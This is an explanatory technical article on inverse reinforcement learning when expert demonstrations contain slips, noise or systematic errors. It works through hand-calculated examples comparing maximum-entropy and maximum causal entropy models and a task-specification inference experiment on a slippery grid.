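# Inferring preferences from expert demonstrations that contain unwanted behaviour

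## Inverse reinforcement learning and how unwanted behaviour enters its data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number that scores each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is known and the reward has to be inferred. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for solving it. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on the closely related problem of inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and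 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have since arrived at much the same formulas.

IRL is useful because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into a congested motorway. A designer might award +1 for every action that narrows the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic beside it, and −1 for every action that widens it. But this reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and each further term needs tuning against the others. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already exist, and they reflect how drivers make these trade-offs. The approach also scales. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, from 2024, estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

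Drivers on entry ramps also brake late, misjudge gaps and skid. Some of the 110 million trips presumably include a missed turn. None of this carries a label. In what follows, *unwanted behaviour* means anything in a recording that the expert would have avoided if able, or would reject on seeing it. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever is being recorded, however good they are.)

### States, actions and weights

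A woman cycles to work through a park, on a path with a puddle along its left side. Her *state* is her position on the path. Her *actions* are steering left, right or straight on. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, steering straight keeps her on the path on a dry day but sometimes puts her in the puddle on an icy one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *demonstration* is one recorded ride, stored as a sequence of states and, if they were recorded, actions.

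Most IRL methods do not try to learn a separate reward for every state. They start from *features*, descriptions of events that might matter (touching water, a minute spent on the road), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here the first feature, $\phi_1$, might be 1 when the wheel is in the water and 0 otherwise, and the *reward weight* $w_1$ is how much each such event changes the reward. A cyclist who hates wet feet has a large negative $w_1$. The designer chooses the features and the algorithm estimates the weights from the data, so it cannot learn a preference that no feature describes.

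The *feature count* is the average number of times a feature occurs per trajectory (published definitions usually discount later occurrences a little). Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's average total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature counts. A policy with the same feature counts as the expert therefore earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the expert's true weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm based on this result. The algorithm gets close to the expert's performance under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

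Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list three conditions for the method: the learner knows the transition model well enough to plan with it, the reward is a linear combination of features, and the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. Real cyclists regularly fail to meet the last condition.

### How the weights move

The methods that follow from here mostly belong to the maximum-entropy family, which drops the demand for a perfect expert. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its main member step by step. Many policies match the expert's feature counts, and the method picks the most random of them, on the principle that one should assume nothing beyond what the data require. (Two versions exist, trajectory-level maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy, and they differ over what the expert can do about chance.)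 The reward weights come out of the calculation as the multipliers that enforce the match. In practice an algorithm finds them by starting with a guess and repeating one small correction:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(\mu_{\text{demonstrated}} - \mu_{\text{expected}}(w)\bigr)$$

The first $\mu$ is the feature count in the demonstrations, the second is the count that the model of the expert predicts under the current weights, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight on water rises when the expert touches water more often than the current weights predict, and falls when she touches it less often. The corrections stop when the two counts match.

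The first count is a tally from the recordings. The second can be computed with a transition model. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the ride to compute how good each action is under the current weights. It gives every action a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage over the alternatives, then runs the resulting policy forward through the transition model and counts the puddles.

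Without a transition model, the algorithm can estimate the expected count from trajectories sampled from another policy, giving more influence to those that score well under the current weights. Arora and Doshi describe an early method of this kind, relative entropy IRL, which samples from a given baseline policy, and a later one, guided cost learning, which keeps improving the policy it samples from. Gleave and Toyer caution that the theory behind guided cost learning holds only where each action has only one possible outcome. It therefore doesn't cover an icy path, where the same action can have different outcomes.

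These methods set every weight by comparing the count in the recordings with an expected count, so an error in the expected count distorts the weights as much as an error in the recordings.

### A slip, a jerk and a false belief

Suppose the cyclist dislikes wet feet, but the log shows her front wheel in the puddle. At least three things could have gone wrong.

She may have steered straight and slid on the ice. That is a *slip*, in which the environment produces an outcome that she did not intend when she chose her action. Or she may have sneezed and jerked the handlebars to the left. That is *action noise*, a random error in her choice of action. Or she may falsely believe that the gravel on the right side of the path punctures tyres. She has never tested this, so she rides through the water every morning to spare her tyres. That is a *systematic error*, a mistake that a person repeats because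 of a false belief or a bias.

Here is what a log would hold in each case, with a deliberate splash added for comparison.

| What happened | What she was trying to do | Steering | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Stay dry | Straight | Puddle |
| Action noise | Stay dry | Left | Puddle |
| Systematic error | Protect her tyres from harmless gravel | Left | Puddle |
| Deliberate choice | Ride through the water | Left | Puddle |

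The analyst needs to know what she was trying to do, but no log contains that. If the log holds only positions, all four rows are the same. If it also records steering, the analyst can tell the slip from the other three, but only if they know about the ice. Otherwise, steering straight and ending up in the puddle looks impossible. Those three rows stay identical on any single ride. Over many rides, the sneeze turns out to be rare and irregular, which helps a little, but the false belief looks more and more like a preference because she acts on it so reliably.

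The border between a slip and action noise depends partly on where the action is recorded. If a robot expert's motor misfires, the event is a slip when the log stores the command sent to the motor, but it looks like an odd choice of action when the log stores what the motor did. Arora and Doshi treat noise in the expert's actuators as part of the dynamics and warn that the transition model has to represent it precisely. With people, it is harder to decide where the action should be recorded. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal posted online, argues that the usual algorithms often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. For example, a video of the park can show a bicycle turning left, but it takes interpretation to conclude that the rider turned it.

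Systematic error is the oddest of the three because the person making it is acting sensibly given her own beliefs. Pitkow (2019) builds a method for studying animals on this assumption. An animal that looks suboptimal to the experimenter may be choosing the best action under its own internal model of the world, and so be solving a different problem from the one the experimenter scores it on. On that view, the observer must infer the animal's beliefs as well as its preferences. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) similarly distinguish a demonstrator's reward bias from the variance of her actions. They argue that standard imitation methods inherit the deficiencies of bad demonstrators because they treat all demonstrators alike.

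An analyst can also mistake a sensible choice for an error. Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal decision-maker generally has no reason to randomise, and that economists explain apparently random choices by assuming that the observer sees only part of what the chooser sees. The cyclist may have swerved into the puddle to avoid a dog that isn't recorded in the log. An analyst who dismissed that ride as a blunder would lose good evidence about what the cyclist values.

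### Sought, tolerated or suffered

A raw count of puddles therefore cannot show whether the cyclist sought the water, tolerated it for the sake of something else, or rode through it unwillingly. The comparison in the update rule is supposed to distinguish these cases, and some invented figures show how much the result depends on it.

Suppose three of ten recorded rides go through the puddle, giving a demonstrated count of 0.3, and all the weights start at zero, so the modelled cyclist steers at random. With the ice in the transition model, random steering lands in the water on half of all rides. The difference is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the weight on water falls. This is correct because the real cyclist gets wet less often than somebody who didn't care, so she is probably trying to stay dry.

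If the recordings stay the same but the model leaves out the ice, random steering on the dry path reaches the puddle on, say, one ride in ten. The difference becomes 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the weight rises until the modelled cyclist likes water enough to steer into it on three rides in ten.

Even for slips, a correct transition model isn't always enough. Gleave and Toyer's derivation assumes at one point that outcomes in the demonstrations occur as often as the transition model predicts, which they call a reasonable approximation for large data sets. Ten rides are too few to rely on that approximation. If bad luck put her in the water six times, the difference would be 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, and the first correction would go the wrong way even though the model is correct.

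The maximum-entropy model partly accounts for action noise by treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes. But it assumes that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose, whereas a sneeze is as likely beside a canal as beside a puddle. If the cyclist's jerks of the handlebars are likewise unrelated to the danger, the model will tend to underestimate how much she minds the water.

The model cannot correct for her false belief about gravel. She rides through the puddle every morning, so the demonstrated count is 1. The transition model, which may be entirely accurate, includes an easy dry route on the right. The method can only infer that she likes water or, if the designer included gravel among the features, that she dislikes gravel for its own sake. The second inference is nearer the truth, but a system acting on it will still keep her off gravel after somebody has explained to her about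 the tyres.

### The all-zero reward is a different problem

In IRL, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. This difficulty is better known than the problem of unwanted behaviour in the demonstrations, and the two are easily confused. In the extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue. They responded by preferring rewards that make the expert's action better than the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible and, among those, rewards with small values.

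Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every weight doesn't change which policies are optimal. The ambiguity matters when two rewards agree wherever the expert went but disagree in states she never visited, as Gleave and Toyer note. For example, demonstrations in a park without a cliff can't show how the cyclist feels about cliffs. Theorems give the conditions under which behaviour determines the reward.

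Even a flawless expert's real reward is hard to identify. It belongs to the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Unwanted behaviour can remove the real reward from this set. For example, someone who hates wet feet but rides through an avoidable puddle is not behaving optimally, so a method that assumes optimality will rule out her real reward and choose among the remaining ones.

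Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, either. The maximum-entropy methods rule out the all-zero reward, because steering would be random under that reward and the cyclist's counts don't look random. But they still match her counts with the accidents included. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reports that Ng and Russell themselves listed suboptimal behaviour by the agent as an important problem for later research.

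### When a system optimises the recovered weights

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, a wrongly inferred reward is dangerous because a system can carry it into new situations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That is the reason for recovering a reward instead of copying a policy, but a wrong reward is just as transferable. A copy of the cyclist's policy would ride into the puddle about as often as she did on that path, while a system that had inferred a positive weight on water would also favour puddles in the next town, where there may be no ice and many puddles.

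A system that optimises the inferred reward may also show the unwanted behaviour more often than the expert did. The maximum-entropy model with the wrong weight still predicts only three wet rides in ten, because it treats choices as partly random. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises the same reward drops this randomness, so it will take the puddle on every ride where the bonus for water exceeds the penalty for getting there. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a policy that matches the expert's feature counts in the environment where she produced them. Such a policy does about as well as she did and rides through puddles about as often. The guarantee does not cover a system that optimises the learned weights in a different environment.

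## A choice between two slippery routes, calculated by hand

The invented puddle figures gave only the direction of the first correction to the weight. With a smaller invented example, we can find the weight exactly and check it with a calculator. The answer depends on which maximum-entropy model the analyst uses and on what the analyst believes about the ice.

The cyclist now has two icy paths to work, and each ride is a single choice between them. The paths differ only in the probability that she ends up in the water, which is 0.1 on the right path and 0.3 on the left. She goes right on 90% of rides, so she ends up in the water on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%, of all rides. Three quarters of these wet rides are on the right path, even though it is the safer one. The only feature is water, so a dry ride scores 0, a wet ride scores $w$, and the task is to find $w$. We assume for now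 that there are enough recordings for the frequencies to be exact.

### When the rider can choose only the path

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built their model on the fact that a person choosing an action doesn't yet know how chance will turn out. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the *average* value of the states it may lead to, and its probability is again proportional to the exponential of that value. Here the right path is worth $0.1w$ and the left path $0.3w$, so

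$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = \frac{e^{0.1w}}{e^{0.3w}} = e^{-0.2w} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9, \qquad w = -\frac{\ln 9}{0.2} \approx -10.99$$

With this weight the model sends her right on 90% of rides and into the water on 12%, as in the recordings.

The number looks large because the paths differ by only 0.2 in their chance of water, yet she is nine times as likely to go right as left. With the same weight, a difference of 1, between certain water and certain dryness, would make her 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely to choose the dry path. A different explanation of her left turns would change the weight.

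### When the model lets her choose her luck

Trajectory-level maximum entropy starts from whole rides. It gives each possible ride a probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau) \propto \underbrace{\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{dynamics}} \; e^{R(\tau)}$$

Only four rides are possible.

| Ride | Dynamics | Dynamics × exponential of reward |
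|---|---|---|
| Right, dry | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right, wet | 0.1 | 0.1 eʷ |
| Left, dry | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Left, wet | 0.3 | 0.3 eʷ |

If $w$ is 0, the wet rides make up 0.4 of a total of 2.0, or 20%. Call this the *indifferent rate*: it is how often somebody who didn't care about water, and picked paths at random, would get wet. For any other weight the odds of a wet ride are $0.4e^w$ to 1.6. Setting them equal to the demonstrated odds of 0.12 to 0.88 gives

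$$w = \ln\frac{0.12/0.88}{0.20/0.80} \approx -0.61$$

The data and the transition model, which is correct, are the same as for the causal weight, but this weight is only about one eighteenth as large. Its sign is correct and the water count matches. But the two right-hand rides make up only 52.5% of the total, so the model predicts that she chooses between the paths almost at random, although she goes right nine times in ten.

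The count still matches because the model has lowered the chance of getting wet on the ice. In the model, only 5.7% of right-hand rides are wet, instead of 10%, and 18.9% of left-hand rides, instead of 30%. A real cyclist who went right 52.5% of the time would get wet on 19.5% of rides, far more than the 12% in the recordings. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, a 2024 paper on inferring rewards in large populations, states the problem generally: the most random distribution over whole paths need not factor into a policy multiplied by the true dynamics.

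### Paying a fixed price for luck

Gleave and Toyer trace the trouble to the way the dynamics enter the formula. Moving the transition probability inside the exponential turns it into a term added to the reward, so the probability of a ride is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(R(\tau) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Bigr)$$

In effect, the modelled agent can choose any possible outcome by accepting a "log cost". For a dry ride, this is ln(1/0.7), about 0.36, on the left path and about 0.11 on the right, however bad the water is. The right path's advantage therefore can't exceed the difference, about 0.25, which limits how strongly the model can favour it. As $w$ goes to minus infinity, the weights of the wet rides go to zero, leaving 0.9 for the right path and 0.7 for the left. The predicted share of right turns approaches 56.25%, so the model can't reach the observed 90% however strongly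 the agent dislikes water.

The equations for planning show the same thing. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the value of an action under each assumption:

$$Q_{\text{trajectory}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s')}\bigr] \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{causal}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and the average is over chance outcomes. Exponentiating before averaging lets one very good outcome dominate several likely bad ones. Levine describes the result as an agent that controls the dynamics as well as its own actions and is penalized for departing from the true dynamics. Such an agent would remove the rare disasters from a risky action, and would then have little reason to avoid that action.

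In the puddle example, this flaw only makes the cyclist look careless. Gleave and Toyer simplify an example from Ziebart's thesis in which the effect is more serious. An agent can take a long, certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The shortcut is always worse on average. But the trajectory-level model penalizes the lucky outcome by only ln 2, about 0.69, so it predicts the shortcut if the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough. IRL uses the model in reverse, so an analyst who sees somebody take the long path learns much less than they should about how bad the −100 state is.

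*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the trajectory-level formula as an approximation for cases where randomness in the transitions has a limited effect on behaviour. The paper modelled Pittsburgh's road network as deterministic, with more than 300,000 road segments, and inferred the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. In this model, a driver who turns left at a junction always ends up on the road to the left. Because each action has only one possible outcome, the two planning equations are identical, and so are the two models.

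The original formula, before approximation, draws an outcome for every action in advance and then lets the agent choose as if it knew them all. On the icy paths it gives a weight of about −1.02 and predicts that the rider takes the right path on 55% of rides, because a rider who can see which path will be slippery today has less reason to prefer the one that is usually safer. The approximation instead treats her as if she could influence the ice. In the maximum causal entropy model of 2010, she can neither foresee the ice nor influence it.

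In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) later derived the trajectory-level formula without relying on the approximation. They proved that, of all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to the bare dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If chance outcomes must also keep their true probabilities, the closest distribution is the maximum causal entropy one. Levine reaches the same correction by starting from planning.

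Snoswell and colleagues also found that the algorithm published in 2008 computes the expected counts only approximately when the dynamics are random. On the icy paths, the algorithm uses the optimistic values to work out how often she goes right, which is never more than 56.25%, and then runs that policy through the true dynamics. The expected water count can't fall below 18.75%, so trying to match 12% pushes the weight towards minus infinity. For the same recordings, one program called "maximum entropy IRL" can therefore return −0.61 while another returns no finite answer.

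A method can also go wrong by maximising the entropy of whole trajectories without changing how the ice behaves. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the "bonus entropy" that a policy then earns from the environment's own randomness. The left path's outcome is less predictable than the right's, so under this method a rider indifferent to water would take the left path 57% of the time and appear to prefer it.

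*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains that assuming success in a model gives more weight to trajectories where chance helped. Yet *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still presents a trajectory-distribution form of the method for stochastic environments, so a student could easily learn the formula before learning about this problem.

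### Spoiling the transition model

So far the analyst has known exactly how slippery the paths are. Suppose instead that the analyst ignores chance and treats each outcome as the cyclist's choice. Wet and dry rides are then equally available, the indifferent rate is 50%, and the weight is ln(0.12/0.88), about −1.99. The cyclist still seems to dislike water, but only because 12% is less than 50%. An expert who slipped on 60% of her rides, on paths where nobody could do better, would seem to like getting wet. Gleave and Toyer extend their caution about guided cost learning to adversarial IRL, another method that needs no transition model, because many of its key results hold only for deterministic environments.

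Now suppose that the analyst has a transition model with some ice in it, but too little. It puts the chance of water at 0 on the right path and 0.1 on the left. It correctly ranks the left path as the wetter one. But its indifferent rate is only 5%, and the cyclist gets wet on 12% of rides, so the trajectory-level weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{0.12/0.88}{0.05/0.95} \approx +0.95$$

The method has concluded that a woman who takes the drier path nine times in ten enjoys getting wet.

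Switching to maximum causal entropy doesn't help if the analyst still fits the water count. Under the false model, even a rider who always goes left gets wet on only 10% of rides, so no policy reaches 12%. Each correction therefore raises $w$ again, and it diverges to plus infinity. This violates a condition of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's theorem, which requires the feature counts to be achievable. They are guaranteed to be achievable when the demonstrations and the model share the same dynamics.

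Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study what happens to maximum causal entropy IRL when they don't. They compare the policy learned from an expert who acts under the learner's dynamics with the policy learned from an expert who acts under different ones, and bound the difference in performance between them by

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d$$

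where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $d$ is the largest total difference in outcome probabilities for any action (0.4 in the spoiled example). So small errors in the dynamics can do only limited harm to the policy, although the limit loosens quickly for agents that look far ahead. The bound concerns performance and promises nothing about the sign of a weight. It also presupposes that a matching policy exists.

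Viano and colleagues offer a test for that, which requires a certain system of linear equations to have a solution. They state that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, but the icy paths example seems to show that the test needs one more. Here, the equations have the solution of going left with probability 1.2 and right with probability −0.2. Unless the test also rules out negative probabilities, it passes a case in which no real policy can match the recordings.

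The fitted weight can be infinite even when the transition model is perfect. Under the true dynamics, every policy results in a wet ride between 10% and 30% of the time, and the cyclist's 12% is close to the lower limit. In a sample of 100 rides, she would have ten or fewer wet ones about a third of the time. An exact causal fit to such a count would send $w$ to minus infinity. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey suggest the usual remedies of letting the counts match within a small margin or penalising large weights.

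### What the steering record adds

If the log records which path she took, the analyst can fit her choices and ignore the outcomes. Under the false model, the right path is worth 0 and the left path $0.1w$. Odds of nine to one in favour of the right path then require $e^{-0.1w} = 9$, so $w \approx -21.97$. This weight has the correct sign but is twice the causal weight from the true model, because the false model halves the difference between the paths, and a stronger dislike is then needed to explain the same behaviour.

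Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey did something similar for games with several players, where the observed counts might be impossible given the current guess about the other players. They replaced the observed count with the count that the model predicts from the observed actions. For the cyclist, that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, instead of 12%. The eleven percentage points removed are slips that the false model didn't account for.

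This protection depends on the model ranking the paths correctly. If the model swaps them, with 0.3 on the right and 0.1 on the left, a causal fit to her actions gives a weight of +10.99, since she seems to seek out the wetter path. A causal fit to the water count still gives −10.99 under the same swapped model. This second fit gets the correct weight by predicting that she goes left nine times in ten, which anyone with the steering record could see is false.

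That suggests an easier way to use the record. She goes right and gets wet on 9% of all rides, which can never happen under the model with no water on the right path. A program that compares only total water counts will miss this, but an analyst who tabulates outcomes by path will see it and can correct the model before fitting any weights.

The table collects the main results. "Count" means the overall frequency of water and "actions" means her choice of path.

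| Model of the expert | Assumed chance of water, right / left | Fitted to | Weight on water | Predicted share going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.1 / 0.3 (true) | Count or actions | −10.99 | 90% |
| Trajectory-level | 0.1 / 0.3 (true) | Count | −0.61 | 52.5% |
| Outcomes freely chosen | None | Count | −1.99 | 50% |
| Trajectory-level | 0 / 0.1 | Count | +0.95 | 46% |
| Causal | 0 / 0.1 | Count | Runs to +∞ | Falls towards 0% |
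| Causal | 0 / 0.1 | Actions | −21.97 | 90% |

### Sign, size and what a machine would do

Write $d$ for the demonstrated rate of water and $b$ for the indifferent rate. The trajectory-level weight in every case above is

$$w = \ln\frac{d/(1-d)}{b/(1-b)}$$

As with the update rule, the sign depends on which of the two rates is higher. A model with water at 0.06 on the right and 0.18 on the left has an indifferent rate of exactly 12%, so it yields a weight of zero: the cyclist appears not to care. A causal fit to the count changes sign at the same point, since at $w = 0$ both models have her choosing at random. (With several features that tend to occur together, each weight also depends on the others, and the rule is only a guide.)

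Sampled baseline trajectories can also supply $b$. Snoswell and colleagues show that when all trajectories have the same length, the trajectory-level model is equivalent to relative entropy IRL with a baseline policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

With the true dynamics, $b$ is 20% in both models, but the weight is −10.99 in one and −0.61 in the other. This difference doesn't affect what a machine does if it maximises the learned reward on these two paths. The machine goes right every time and gets wet on 10% of rides, slightly less often than the cyclist does.

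Now the machine can also take a third path, which is always dry but reduces the reward by 1 unit, perhaps because it is long. With a weight of −10.99, the right path reduces the reward by 1.10 on average, so the machine takes the dry one. With a weight of −0.61, the average reduction is only 0.06, so the machine takes the right path despite the ice.

A machine with the weight of +0.95 goes left every time. It gets wet on 30% of rides, two and a half times as often as the woman it learned from. If someone opens a path through a ford, where it is certain to get wet, the machine chooses that path over both old routes, even if the detour carries a penalty of up to about 0.67 units.

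## A slippery grid with lava and water: six unlabelled demonstrations

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) applies the causal model to an agent that makes ten choices in a row and has a task with several parts, whereas the cyclist on the icy paths made one choice per ride and had one thing to avoid. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an eight-by-eight grid, and at every step there is a 1 in 32 chance that it slips and moves left instead. Within ten steps it has to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching a red tile, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

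The learner receives the correct transition model and six demonstrations, which include both the positions and the chosen actions. Five complete the task. In the other, the agent keeps slipping left and runs out of time before it can dry off. The demonstrations aren't labelled as successes or failures. Some of the successes are also flawed, because the slipping makes every demonstration that stays out of the water suboptimal.

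### A task instead of weights

The learner chooses a *task specification*, a rule that sorts every possible recording into successes and failures, rather than estimating reward weights for lava, water and so on. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) illustrate why in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They fitted ordinary reward weights to demonstrations on a similar grid, and an agent maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a yellow tile. When they removed one yellow tile and kept the reward the same, the best route under that reward ran through the lava, whereas the rule "never touch lava" means the same on both grids.

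A specification can also depend on the past. Whether the agent may recharge depends on whether it has been in the water since it last dried off, which its present position doesn't show. But a specification is either satisfied or violated, so the learner can't express that touching lava is worse than arriving one step late.

### Scoring a candidate task

To test a candidate task, the program gives a finished recording a reward of $\theta$ if it satisfies the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. This is maximum causal entropy IRL with a single feature, "task completed", whose reward weight is $\theta$ and whose feature count is the success rate.

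The planning works as in the causal model of the cyclist, except that values now belong to whole histories. With $h$ for everything that has happened so far, and $h'$ for the same history one step later,

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(h')\bigr], \qquad V(h) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(h,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid h) = e^{Q(h,a)-V(h)}$$

The average is over slipping and not slipping, and $V(h)$ combines the values of the four actions.

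The program can then find $\theta$ by binary search, because the modelled agent completes the task more reliably as $\theta$ grows. The search adjusts $\theta$ until the predicted success rate equals the share of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate, which is five in six for the true task.

Finally, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions and slips, and divides the product by the corresponding product for an agent that acts at random. Both agents face the same ice, so the slip probabilities cancel:

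$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{task})}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{random action})} = \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{1/4}$$

The sum runs over every action in every demonstration, so a slip adds no penalty of its own. The score depends on how likely an agent with that task would be to make the same choices before and after the slip. The failed demonstration still has an indirect effect, because it lowers the success rate that $\theta$ has to match. Since the real agent failed through bad luck, this makes the modelled agent a little more careless than the real one.

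The comparison with random action is necessary because "do anything" is also a task, and every demonstration completes it. An agent with that task has no reason to prefer any action, so its score is exactly zero. Any other candidate task has to explain the demonstrations better than random action does.

Because a candidate may depend on the whole history, a naive program would have to go through every sequence of actions and slips. With four actions and two possible outcomes per step, ten steps allow 8¹⁰ sequences, or about a billion. Many of these lead to equivalent situations, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge those situations in a compressed decision tree called a binary decision diagram. For the true task, the diagram has 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

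### Eight combinations of three rules

The published test compares eight candidates, which are all the possible combinations of three rules.

| Reach a yellow tile | Avoid lava | Don't recharge while wet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 27 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 15 |
| Yes | – | – | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 4 |
| – | – | – | 0 |
| – | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| – | – | Yes | −10 |
| – | Yes | – | −22 |

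The true task, in the top row, scores highest by a wide margin despite the unlabelled failure. A score of 27 means that an agent pursuing this task is e²⁷, or about 500 billion, times as likely to produce the demonstrations as an agent acting at random. Its lead of 12 over the runner-up corresponds to a factor of about 160,000. These ratios are large because small differences in probability multiply over many actions. If each demonstration contains ten actions, the six contain sixty, and a score of 27 means that the model gives a typical recorded action a probability of about 39%, compared with 25% for random action.

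The three candidates that score below zero contain only prohibitions, and both prohibitions belong to the true task. Adding "avoid lava" to "reach a yellow tile" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it once the drying rule is included raises the score from 15 to 27. A learner that tested one rule at a time would have discarded the lava rule.

The negative scores probably arise because an agent whose only goal is to avoid lava would keep well away from it. All six demonstrations apparently avoid lava, so the fitted $\theta$ is very large and the modelled agent is very cautious. The real agent was also trying to recharge, and presumably passed close to the lava on its way. But this doesn't explain why the two prohibitions together score better than either does alone.

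The list of candidates made the test much easier, because the learner only had to decide which parts of the correct answer to include, and the list contained no plausible wrong rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find candidates, and how probable each one should be before the learner sees any data. They call the second question essential for avoiding overfitting, particularly with only one or two demonstrations.

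### Learning a task from one failure

The paper opens with an example in which an agent tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but wind blows it off course and it never completes the task. Someone who sees both the intended moves and the actual path can still tell what it was trying to do.

A one-step version lets us check this by hand. Suppose the yellow tile is immediately to the right of the agent, which has one move and a 1 in 32 chance of slipping left. It chooses right and slips. The observed success rate of zero is weak evidence of how competent the agent usually is, so the analyst assumes a rate of 0.9, as the paper does for its own example. To succeed that often, the agent must choose right with probability 0.9 × 32/31, or about 0.93. A random agent chooses right with probability 0.25. The failed attempt is therefore about 3.7 times as likely from an agent that wants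 the yellow tile as from a random one.

This works only if the log contains the action. If it contained only positions, the analyst would see just a move to the left. An agent that wanted the yellow tile would make that move 5.4% of the time, mostly by slipping, and a random agent would make it 27% of the time, so the move would be five-to-one evidence against the correct task.

The analyst also needs to know about the ice, because without it the slip looks impossible, as the cyclist's did. A moderate error does less harm. Doubling the assumed slip probability to 1 in 16 changes the factor only from 3.7 to 3.8. But at 1 in 8, no agent could succeed more than 87.5% of the time. The assumed rate of 0.9 would then be impossible and the fit would fail, as it did for the cyclist's 12% under a model with too little ice. In his dissertation, *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte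 (2022) hopes that the method will tolerate differences between the analyst's model and the agent's, provided that the model can represent common behaviour. The 2019 experiments use the correct transition model throughout, so they don't test this.

The paper's own example has fifteen steps and the same slip probability. Under the causal model, the failed path in that example is more than three times as likely given the true task as it is given any of the alternatives, which are "avoid lava" alone, "reach a yellow tile" alone and random action.

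### Why the older model ranks the true task last

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia ran the same failed path through the trajectory-level model from 2017. The scores were −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "reach a yellow tile" and −3.17 for the true task. The true task came last, and all three candidates did worse than random action.

The older formula explains why. If $d$ is the demonstrator's success rate at a task and $b$ is the success rate of random action, the model multiplies the probability of a recording under random action by

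$$\frac{d}{b}\ \text{ if it satisfies the task,} \qquad \frac{1-d}{1-b}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The weight on completing the task follows the same formula as the trajectory-level weight on water. A competent demonstrator fails less often than a random agent, so a single failure always counts against the task. With $d$ fixed at 0.9, the factor for a failure is $0.1/(1-b)$, which is smallest for the task that a random agent completes least often. Adding a rule to a task can only make random success rarer, so the complete task must rank last.

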